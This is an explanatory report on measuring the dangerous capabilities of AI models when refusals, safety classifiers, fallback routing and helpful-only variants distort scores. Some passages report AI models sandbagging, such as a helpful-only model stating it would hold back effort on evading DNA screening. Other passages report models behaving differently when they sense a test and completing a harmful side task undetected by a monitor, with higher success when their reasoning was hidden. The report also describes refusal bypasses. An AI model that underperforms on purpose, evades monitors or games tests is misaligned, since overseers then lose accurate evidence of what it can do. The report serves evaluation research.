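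All of these methods depend on knowing when a safeguard has acted, but at launch one of Anthropic's safeguards acted without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, which described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models. An evaluator could easily mistake an answer that this safeguard had made worse for the model's best effort, and no scoring rule would correct the mistake. Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that it triggers fallback to an Opus model, like the others.

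### The filter changes while the weights stay the same

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Some users thought the model had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recounts that an outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

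Mercor, a company that publishes tests of professional work, compared the two releases:

| Mercor's test | Original Fable 5 | Re-released Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| General agent tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging. Someone who didn't know the filter's history would think the model had lost that one skill.

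Anthropic's next change, a retraining of the biology classifier on August 7, instead cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. A biology score that includes fallback answers could therefore differ between June and late August because of these two changes, without any change in Fable 5. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker fallback model, so the update would help an evaluator far more with everyday health questions than with a hazardous task.

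Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1, again with identical weights. This time Anthropic listed both in one table of results. They differed by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which paddo attributes to cybersecurity safeguards being triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A comparison like this is the cleanest measure of how much a filter lowers scores, because the model and the tasks stay the same. Fallback can make a test of safeguards as hard to interpret as a test of skill. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

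The system card for Fable 5.1 describes its cybersecurity classifiers as less prone to false alarms than Fable 5's were at launch, but still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output on its index, measured in *tokens*, the pieces of words that models read and write. This can't be compared directly with the 8% it had recorded for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks, or with Anthropic's "fewer than 5%", which was a share of sessions.

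Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, use the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are one underlying model. Most of Anthropic's applications now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. API customers must set up fallback themselves.

The results on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, need careful reading for this reason. Most of the figures in the Fable 5.2 column are for Fable with its safeguards on. In the cybersecurity and protein design rows, that column gives figures for Mythos 5.2 instead, and the Opus 5.5 figures are "without safeguards". This is a sensible way to report capability, and the page labels each case. But a Fable 5.2 user couldn't reproduce the 76.3% that the column gives for a cybersecurity test. On one science test the page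 gives scores for both Fable and Mythos, and they are close (74.6% and 75.3%).

Outside evaluators usually can't make this comparison. Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so they could test only Fable 5 with its filters on. Even a Mythos score can include refusals that the model learned in training.

### How OpenAI handles flagged requests

OpenAI has also passed flagged requests to weaker models. In February 2026, a user of its coding agent Codex asked for GPT-5.3-Codex, then posted a log on the forum Hacker News that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that a classifier rerouted suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, and that repeated flags could cause everything a user sent to be rerouted. By April, users could see the switch from a notice in the product and from the model's name in the log. Ordinary development work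 often triggered the switch.

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-5.6. An extra automated check delays the answer, then releases or blocks it. The user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, but OpenAI states that this control will not silently switch models in Codex.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, flagged cybersecurity requests in the API can produce an error, and repeated flags can lead to suspended access for a user or a whole organisation. Testing software may score a refusal, such as Anthropic's, as zero but drop or retry a task that ends in an error. The same kind of block could then count as a failure for Anthropic's model but be left out of the results for OpenAI's.

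*Path to Astra* (2026) describes both trained refusals in OpenAI's GPT-6 model Astra and separate classifiers around it. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model itself refuses a broader range of requests. The document's cybersecurity results come from Astra with a special level of access for approved defenders, so they don't describe the default product.

Unlike Anthropic's fallback, these account-level rules let earlier requests affect how later ones are handled. After many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run the extra checks on every GPT-5.6 request from the same account, whatever the subject. If an evaluator sends a hundred hazardous questions and then their harmless analogues, the harmless ones may be delayed or blocked because of the hazardous ones. Running the harmless set first, or mixing the two sets and recording the order, would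 at least make that effect visible.

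## Does a model trained not to refuse show what it can really do?

Switching off the filters around a model does not remove the refusals it learned in training. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version trained to help with any request. This gives a much better estimate of capability on tasks that the released model declines. But a helpful-only model can still hesitate over dangerous tasks, and it may differ from the released model in skill as well as willingness. Some evaluators therefore also train a model on the dangerous task itself.

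### What a helpful-only model adds

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model, because it keeps Fable 5's trained refusals.

| Version | Filters on cybersecurity and biology | Refusals learned in training | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | Present | Everyone |
| Mythos 5 | Relaxed | Present | Approved organisations |
| Helpful-only version | Off | Mostly gone | Anthropic and some evaluators it invites |

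The same is true of the current models. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2, but this access does not include a helpful-only version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside evaluators may receive a version without harmlessness training, one with it, or both.

Tests of influence campaigns show why developers need a helpful-only version of a model, one trained not to refuse. In these tests, an agent plans and runs a simulated covert campaign to sway opinion. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the fully trained model refused, so there was no work to grade. The helpful-only version did the task but scored well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own.

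Later helpful-only versions did better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that the company associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model's helpful-only version between the other two, an order that refusal rates could not have shown.

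Anthropic describes these versions slightly differently: Mythos 5 had its safeguards "trained away", Mythos 5.1 had no safeguards, and Opus 5.5 had "reduced safety training". A model that never had safety training could behave differently from one that had less of it or one that had it reversed, so readers can't tell from the label "helpful-only" how much reluctance is left.

### Differences in skill

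A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so its skills may differ too. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 also came from an earlier *snapshot*, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic states in a footnote that it did not directly compare this version with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

The model trained not to refuse could be less or more capable than the final model. The earlier snapshot missed some of the later training, and the training that removes refusals might damage other skills. But safety training might also have made the final model somewhat less capable.

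The results for Mythos 5.1 hint that training a model not to refuse may make it less capable. Experts who used its helpful-only version to plan attacks reported over-optimistic plans, scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and few new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the released model too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the tests made the released model look somewhat less dangerous than it is.

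A developer could check for this by giving the helpful-only version and the final model harmless tasks that neither would refuse. Anthropic ran its automated tests of RNA and virus-shell design on the final Mythos 5 because they did not trigger refusals. Running the helpful-only version on the same tests would show whether its general biology skills match the final model's, but not whether it tries equally hard on dangerous tasks.

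Researchers can make a fuller comparison with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, provides software for this. It measures the *safety gap*, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them stripped out:

safety gap = score without safeguards − score with safeguards

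The researchers tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The safety gap grew with model size, possibly because larger models have more ability for refusals to hide. Suppose a small model can answer 40% of a set of dangerous questions and a large one 80%, and both refuse nine questions in ten. Their scores with safeguards are 4% and 8%, which look similar, but their safety gaps are 36 and 72 points.

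The toolkit also checks the general quality of the model's writing after its safeguards are removed, because clumsy removal could break the model and make the measured safety gap too small.

### Refusals that appear before safety training

Some reluctance may come from a model's earliest training, before it is trained as an assistant. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave harmful requests to several open *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused about half of the requests, and the chat models refused about nine in ten. Both refused only a few percent of harmless requests.

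A model can refuse even without safety training, probably in part because the text it learned from contains many examples of people, and more recently chatbots, declining to help. A developer who wants a fully willing model therefore has to train it to help, and even then it may still sometimes refuse.

### Anthropic's review of 2,440 transcripts

Anthropic looked for this remaining reluctance in 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for Mythos 5. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version, 500 from cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5, and 240 from tests of its AI research skills.

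Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Merely considering such behaviour also counted. The grader gave a separate score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher followed up the nine transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

| What the model did | Transcripts |
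|---|---|
| Considered refusing, then made a concerted effort | 6 |
| Stated an intention not to optimise very hard for part of the task | 2 |
| Decided against a shortcut that would have gamed a benchmark | 1 |

The benchmark case has no bearing on dangerous tasks. The other eight all involved the helpful-only version.

In the two transcripts where the model stated an intention to hold back, the task involved evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The model's reasoning gave safety as the motive for limiting its effort on the evasion. It is unclear whether this made the answers worse, because the task has two competing goals and models often sacrifice some of one just to complete it. Anthropic still called the stated motive concerning because it could lead the model to hide capabilities elsewhere.

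In another excerpt, the model went back and forth over whether to refuse, then submitted a solution with a warning that it would not work against modern screening. It is hard to tell whether that was the best the model could do or whether it held back, as it had just considered doing.

Even if the model had deliberately failed in all eight transcripts, its average success rate across the 1,700 would have fallen by only about half a percentage point. The effect on the DNA screening test alone could be larger, because the clearest cases came from that test.

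### Whether the effect is really small

Anthropic concludes that the model's reluctance adds some uncertainty but probably had no significant effect on the biology results. It argues that the reluctance did not seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work, that experts using the model would have noticed any hesitation, and that several of the most important tests did not involve harmful tasks.

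A separate audit partly supports the claim about the quality of the work. An AI investigator ran about 1,450 investigations on each of the two versions, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour. One of the largest differences was that the helpful-only version acted less consistently with its stated views. It would acknowledge that an AI system should not cooperate with misuse, then cooperate anyway. So a stated doubt is weak evidence that the model held back. But the published audit results leave out cooperation with misuse, and they don't show how good the help was.

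To know whether the work was worse, an evaluator needs to know how well the model would have done with full effort. The final model tends to refuse these tasks, so it can't provide that baseline, but fine-tuning the helpful-only version on the task might.

The review could also have missed reluctance that the model never wrote down. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always write down its awareness of being tested, and it might also not write down a decision to hold back. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found cases where an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 seemed to regard a caveat as important but left it out of the answer. The researchers chose these transcripts because monitoring had already flagged them, so the cases do not show how common the behaviour is.

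The grader was a related model, which may also matter. Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that another Claude had written them. It found no significant bias of this kind in Mythos 5, but Mythos Preview did the grading in the review.

Anthropic's point about experts is reasonable for its red teaming, in which specialists work with the model for long periods and can question it further when an answer looks inadequate. Automated tests have nobody to do this. The company adds that the helpful-only version usually points out the limits of its own work. But the chemists who tested Mythos 5 reported that it presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and they could tell which only by recalculating them. A deliberately wrong figure might have been just as hard to spot.

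Anthropic's best argument against hidden reluctance is that it used harmless tasks, because a model has little reason to hold back on a plant disease problem. But using them introduces the usual doubt about how well a harmless task predicts performance on the hazardous one.

Small errors matter more when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Hidden reluctance does not undermine a finding that a model *has* a dangerous capability. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and any hidden reluctance would only mean that the model is even more capable.

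Anthropic repeated the review for Mythos 5.1 with 500 helpful-only biology transcripts and 300 cybersecurity transcripts from the final model. None scored above 1 for sandbagging or for considering it. This suggests an improvement, though the sample was smaller. If the helpful-only version had hesitated as often as its predecessor (8 times in 1,700), a sample of 500 would contain no cases about 9% of the time.

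Anthropic also reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Those cases may have come from work outside the 500 transcripts, such as the red teaming, or the grader may not have counted ordinary refusals as sandbagging. Reporting plain refusals separately from sandbagging would show which explanation is right.

### Helping because the task looks like a test

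In one biology transcript, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 noted that its task resembled published safety tests and that the answer format suggested an automated evaluation. Anthropic reports that the model justified helping partly on that basis. Several other transcripts from the same test showed similar but less extensive awareness.

This is partly good news for a capability test, because the model did the work. But some of its willingness depended on how the task looked. If an evaluator made the test more realistic, the model might put in less effort and score lower, even though its skill hadn't changed. The same could happen on a hazardous task that looks real, compared with a benign analogue that looks like an exam. An attacker could also disguise a real request as a test.

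A model with its safety training intact can respond the same way. In the flagged transcripts from the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model complied even though it seemed to think the situation was fake and someone was testing whether it would refuse. Such a test would understate the model's refusal rate, though the capability score might be about right.

Awareness of tests is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

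Awareness of being tested can make a model more willing to help because no harm will follow, or it can lead the model to underperform because a high score might bring restrictions. The audits are not capability tests, so evaluators can't use the 43% figure to correct a biology score. To measure the effect, an evaluator could run the same task with and without the signs of a test, such as special answer tags, and compare the attempt rate and the score on the attempts.

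### Training on the task itself

Helpful-only training makes a model more willing to help in general. Fine-tuning can instead target one task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model to imitate correct solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries the task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a high grade. If the solutions or grades are good, both methods counteract holding back, even when the evaluator doesn't know why the model does it.

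*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing its weights. Attackers would be able to retrain the model, so OpenAI did so first. It trained gpt-oss not to refuse, and also trained it on biology tasks with web browsing and on capture-the-flag exercises in cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. This is stronger evidence of limited ability than a low score from a helpful-only model alone, because gpt-oss had also been trained to succeed at the kind of task in question.

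A higher score after fine-tuning may mean that the training revealed a skill the model already had, or that it taught the model a new one. If a few examples raise the score a lot, the model probably had the skill already. The distinction matters less for an argument that the model can't do a dangerous task, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model could teach it the same skill.

### Experiments on models with hidden abilities

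To find out whether fine-tuning reveals hidden skills, researchers need models whose true ability they know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, introduced *password-locked models* for this purpose. These perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The team then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

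A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to unlock a skill. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even those behind different passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked but was less reliable.

Demonstrations of a hazardous task are hazardous to write, so an evaluator might prefer to fine-tune the model on the benign analogue and hope that its effort carries over to the hazardous task. The finding about other skills in the password experiments shows that this can work, at least when the same kind of training hid all the skills.

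*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, also used a harder lock, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing instead of only teaching the model to give weaker answers. The researchers compared fine-tuning with better prompts and with *steering*, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the harder lock. Combining methods helped, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it. These results suggest that a prompt that restores full effort on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge may not do so when the model has to produce a long piece of work.

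In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, sometimes with a single correct demonstration. But it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been. This ambiguity does not matter to an evaluator who wants only the model's best score.

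The researchers add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. They tested only tasks with clear right answers. With ten models and one blue team, they could not estimate how often the method would fail.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) addresses the same weakness. If a test model's hidden knowledge is easy to recover, a method's success may show only that the knowledge was poorly hidden. The paper describes models trained in stages to resist first prompting and then further training. The models must also keep their hidden knowledge, because otherwise evaluators would have nothing to recover. These models are a tougher test than the earlier ones, and because they resist training, success on password-locked models doesn't guarantee that a method will work in general.

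### When fine-tuning puts a limit on risk

In *When Does Capability Elicitation Bound Risk?* (2025), Josh Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers how fine-tuning could fail to bring out a model's full ability. He is more concerned about ordinary failures than about a scheming model deliberately interfering with its own training, which had been other researchers' main worry. A model might do a task best by a method no human would use, so training it to imitate human solutions would make it worse. The developer might also have too few examples. Or, while working through a long task, the model might pick up a skill that ordinary training can't teach efficiently. Whether fine-tuning gets close to a model's limit should therefore be tested for each kind of task.

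Fine-tuning was not the best method for Mythos 5. Anthropic tested whether the model could complete a harmful side task during a longer job without a monitoring model noticing. When the monitor could see its reasoning, Mythos 5 never refused, but its success rate was close to zero. It kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning, despite instructions not to.

| Condition | Undetected success |
|---|---|
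| Visible reasoning, standard prompt | Near 0% |
| Visible reasoning, after fine-tuning | Above the standard prompt, below the optimised prompt |
| Visible reasoning, with an optimised prompt | 9.2% |
| Reasoning hidden from the monitor | 14.4% |

The optimised prompt made the model follow a rigid template that left no room to discuss the side task. Fine-tuning helped less and made the model decline the side task more often. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on successful examples from a different benchmark rather than on the task itself, much as an evaluator might fine-tune on an analogue. The benefit carried over only in part.

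Tool problems can also keep a model's score below what it could achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from exercises where teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold for new biological weapons, but doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning if someone found how to overcome the models' usual failures.

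## How can scores on the harmless and dangerous versions be compared?

Outside evaluators often can't use a helpful-only model or fine-tuning, so they must compare the score on the harmless version with a score on the dangerous version that still includes refusals. Simple arithmetic can separate the refusals from the quality of the attempts, but it can't show how well the model would have done on the tasks it refused. To estimate that, the evaluator needs either an assumption about those tasks or more versions of the test.

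### Splitting a score in two

If every refused task scores zero, then:

observed score = attempt rate × score when attempted

When Andriushchenko and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it attempted 51.1% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and scored 90.1% on those. Multiplying the two gives 46.0%, slightly below the observed overall score of 48.4%. The other 2.4 points came from tasks that GPT-4o refused but still earned partial credit on.

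The same equation holds for the harmless tasks, and dividing one by the other splits the gap between the two scores:

harmful score ÷ harmless score = ratio of attempt rates × ratio of scores when attempted

GPT-4o refused almost none of the harmless tasks and scored 89.9% on them. Its ratio of attempt rates is about 0.51 and its ratio of scores when attempted is 1.00, so refusals account for the whole gap between its scores on the two versions.

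This rule fails when refused tasks earn a lot of credit. In one condition, Andriushchenko and colleagues forced the agent to call a tool. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.5% of the tasks and scored 84.0% on the rest. By this rule, its overall score should have been 13.0%, but it was 29.5%. More than half of that score came from tasks that the grader labelled as refusals. An evaluator who sees such a mismatch should report the credit from refused tasks separately.

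### The tasks a model attempts may not be typical

The score when attempted measures capability without the effect of refusals only if the attempted tasks are typical of the whole set.

Suppose a test has 50 mild questions, of which a model can answer 90%, and 50 severe ones, of which it can answer 30%. Its capability on the whole test is 60%. If it attempts 45 mild questions and 5 severe ones and refuses the rest, it gets about 42 right. Its score when attempted is then 84% (42 of 50), and its observed score is 42% (42 of 100).

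The error can also go the other way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the unpublished AgentHarm tasks it attempted more than doubled after a refusal bypass, which can't have given the model new skills.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models as graders, describes how rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers at all. An evaluator who compares two wordings using only the questions the model answered may therefore be comparing different sets of questions.

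This problem arose in *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on data analysis for the life sciences. Claude Fable 5 answered 108 of the 181 tasks on checking and analysing data, but only 2 of the 22 on forming hypotheses. It averaged 76.1% on those two, while the best of the eight ranked models averaged 72.8% on hypothesis tasks. A table without attempt rates would therefore have put Fable 5 first on hypothesis tasks. *DISCERN* leaves it out of the ranking and reports how many tasks it answered beside each score.

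They also checked whether Fable 5 had refused the harder tasks, measuring difficulty by the points that the eight other models lost. Those models lost 30.9% of the points on the tasks Fable 5 refused and 26.2% on the tasks it answered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Refusals depended much more on the subject. Fable 5 refused all ten data checks on protein stability, where the other models lost less than 15% of the points, but answered all four tasks that linked predicted gene activity to disease, where they lost about two thirds.

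If a model answers some tasks in every group of related tasks, an evaluator can score each group separately and weight each score by the group's share of the full test. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of the 32 groups, so those groups have no scores to weight.

Counting refusals as wrong answers avoids the selection problem but changes what the score measures. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that models can't raise their accuracy by declining hard questions. This makes sense when developers want a high score, but they usually want a low score on a dangerous-capability test, where the same rule rewards refusal.

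### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can avoid assumptions about the refused tasks by considering both extremes. The model might have failed all of them or completed all of them, so:

observed score ≤ capability ≤ observed score + refusal rate

The economist Charles Manski proposed this treatment of missing data in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, which here is the refusal rate. The table applies the formula to AgentHarm's public test set.

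| Model | Range when asked directly | Range after bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% to 98.7% | 68.7% to 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% to 97.3% | 72.7% to 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% to 63.0% | 62.0% to 62.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% to 83.3% | 80.5% |

The direct results can't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better at these tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the bypass, Claude's lowest possible score is above GPT-3.5 Turbo's highest possible score, so Claude is better whatever we assume about the refused tasks.

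A range is too wide to inform a decision when it includes the threshold for that decision. If an evaluator's concern begins at 70%, the bypass results put GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 above that threshold and GPT-3.5 Turbo below it, but they don't show which side Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls on. The direct results don't settle this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran ran into the same problem in 1953, when he tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were often too conservative.

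An evaluator who calculates the upper limit by adding the whole refusal rate to the score counts partial credit on refused tasks twice. For Claude 3 Opus with forced tool calls, this gives 114%, which is impossible. Subtracting that credit first lowers GPT-4o's upper limit from 97.3% to 94.9%.

The other correction is for hedging, because the formula assumes the model tried fully on every task it didn't refuse. In the earlier coding example, where the model succeeded on 25 of 100 tasks and refused 30, counting only the refusals as missing gives a range of 25% to 55%. Counting the 25 hedged and substituted answers as missing too widens the range to 25% to 80%.

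Assumptions can narrow the range. The strongest common assumption is that the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on those it attempted. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) shows that this kind of assumption reduces the range to a single value, which for GPT-4o is its score on attempted tasks, 90.1%. A weaker assumption, that the refused tasks were no easier than the others, only lowers the upper limit to 90.1%. If GPT-4o would have done half as well on the refused tasks, its capability would be about 68%. Reporting several such figures shows readers how much the result depends on the assumption. Even the weaker assumption may not hold, since Fable 5 refused easy protein tasks.

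### Keeping only the pairs where the harmless version succeeds

Worst-case bounds use only the dangerous tasks. The harmless versions can show whether a model has at least the skills that the two share.

*Lumen-bench*, the test of tool use described earlier, works this way. It runs 11 pairs of workplace requests on 30 models, in five languages and with two sets of standing instructions, for a total of 3,300 pairs of results.

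The harmful-action rate of 11.24% is based on 261 of the 2,323 pairs in which a model had completed the harmless request, excluding the five models used to develop the scoring. The 95% confidence interval, 5.03% to 18.53%, is wide for such a large sample because the behaviour varies mostly between models, so the researchers treated each model as one unit when estimating uncertainty. Four models (three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.3-70B) account for 187 of the 261 harmful actions.

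Across all 30 models, keeping only the pairs in which the model completed the harmless request barely changed the result, from 9.48% to 9.92%. This restriction matters more for individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both took no harmful actions in 110 pairs. Gemini completed all 110 harmless requests, so a lack of basic skill with the tools probably doesn't explain its record. Claude completed only 61, and in the other 49 pairs it may have avoided harmful actions only because it failed to use the tools.

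The 11.24% figure measures propensity, or how often models do something harmful with a kind of operation that they can carry out for a legitimate purpose. It doesn't measure how well they could do the harmful task, because a refusal and a failed attempt both count as no harmful action. It also doesn't estimate how often models cause harm in ordinary use, because it comes from only 11 pairs of requests. The requests within a pair also differ in more than intent. In one pair, the harmless request is to pay an authorised invoice and the harmful one is to pay a bribe.

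Success on the harmless version is also an imperfect test of skill. In 42 pairs, a model took the harmful action but failed the harmless request, and 18 of these pairs came from Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in grading may be part of the reason. A program checked whether the model used the exact tool and details in the harmless tasks, while a language model judged the harmful ones.

A capability test can use the same filter but measure success on the hazardous task instead of harmful action. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 benign analogues, then passes 20 of the 80 matching hazardous tasks. In the 60 pairs where it failed only the hazardous task, it has shown the skills that both tasks share, so those failures must come from refusal, holding back, bad luck or something extra that the hazardous task demands. More versions of the test can help separate these causes.

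### Two models and three wordings

The most informative simple design is to give both versions of the task to both the production model and a helpful-only model. A third, harmless version with unfamiliar wording controls for the effect of strange vocabulary, as UnicornMath did for EvilMath. The scores below are invented.

| | Benign analogue | Harmless but unfamiliar wording | Hazardous task |
|---|---|---|---|
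| Production model | 80 | not tested | 20 |
| Helpful-only model | 78 | 66 | 60 |

The production model's gap is 60 points, which the other scores divide into three parts:

1. **Refusal and other holding back: 42 points.** The helpful-only model's gap is only 18 points (78 − 60), so 42 of the 60 points disappear when the model no longer has its trained refusals.
2. **Unfamiliar wording: 12 points.** The helpful-only model loses this much when the wording changes but the task stays harmless (78 − 66).
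3. **Remainder: 6 points.** This is the difference between the unfamiliar harmless version and the hazardous task (66 − 60).

The first part is 42 points rather than 40 (60 − 20) because the helpful-only model scores 2 points lower than the production model on the analogue. The calculation assumes the same 2-point gap on the hazardous task, so the production model would score 62 there if it tried fully.

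Evaluators can use the attempt rate to divide the 42 points further. If the production model attempts half of the hazardous tasks, refusals alone would lower its score from 62 to 31. Its actual score of 20 is another 11 points lower, which suggests that it also held back on some tasks it attempted. This again assumes that the attempted tasks are typical.

The whole division depends on several other assumptions. The helpful-only model must make a full effort on the hazardous task, because any reluctance would be counted in the remainder. The third version must be as unfamiliar as the hazardous one and require the same work. Both models must have the same tools, time and prompts. The effects must also be additive, so that unfamiliar wording lowers the production model's score by the same 12 points as the helpful-only model's.

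That last assumption is easy to check by filling in the empty cell. If only the wording matters, the production model should score about 68 on the unfamiliar harmless version (80 − 12). A score of 40 would suggest that its safeguards react to unfamiliar terms even in harmless tasks. Some of the 42 points would then be over-refusal caused by vocabulary.

The 6-point remainder is the hardest part to interpret because it could reflect an extra skill that the hazardous task needs, residual reluctance, or chance. Opposite effects can also offset each other. If the hazardous task were 5 points easier than the analogue and reluctance lowered its score by 11 points, the remainder would still be 6.

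### Blank answers in school tests

Researchers in educational testing have long studied missing answers. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* describes the three standard categories, shown here with examples from AI testing.

| Category | Whether an answer is missing depends on | Example in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the answers | A server fault deletes some results. |
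| Missing at random | Only the answers the tester can see | The test stops after three recorded failures. |
| Missing not at random | The missing answers themselves | A model declines the questions it knows most about. |

In the first category, the score on attempted tasks is a fair estimate. In the second, the tester can correct for the pattern using the recorded answers. In the third, the tester can't tell from the recorded answers alone how large the error is. Refusals often fall in the third category because safety training teaches a model to decline particular content, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

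Since 2015, PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, has ignored questions that a pupil didn't reach by the end of a section, but it marks skipped questions as wrong, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. A task that a filter blocks before the model sees it is like an unreached question, and a task that the model refuses is like a skipped one. But a pupil who skips a question often doesn't know the answer, whereas a model may refuse a question it could answer correctly.

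Specialists disagree about PISA's rule. Some think testers should never mark a blank as wrong. Others argue that the choice depends on what the score is meant to describe, so data can't settle it. In AI testing, a refusal counts as a failure if the score is meant to describe how useful a product is, but as missing information if it is meant to describe capability.

*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) compares statistical models that avoid a fixed rule for handling blank answers. One kind estimates two hidden quantities for each test-taker, ability and the tendency to respond. It assumes that once these are known, a blank gives no further information about whether the answer would have been right. In the Mislevy-Wu model, by contrast, the chance of a blank can depend on whether the answer to that question would have been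 right.

The more flexible statistical model suits refusals better, because an AI model may decline a question about a toxin because it detects that the answer is dangerous. But such methods rely on patterns across many test-takers and questions. If every available AI model refuses a topic, the estimate for that topic depends almost entirely on the assumptions, and it is more honest to report worst-case bounds.

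### Tasks that are unusually hard for one group

Test designers also check questions for *differential item functioning*. They compare people from two groups who have the same overall ability. If one group does worse on a particular question, the question may be measuring something besides that ability.

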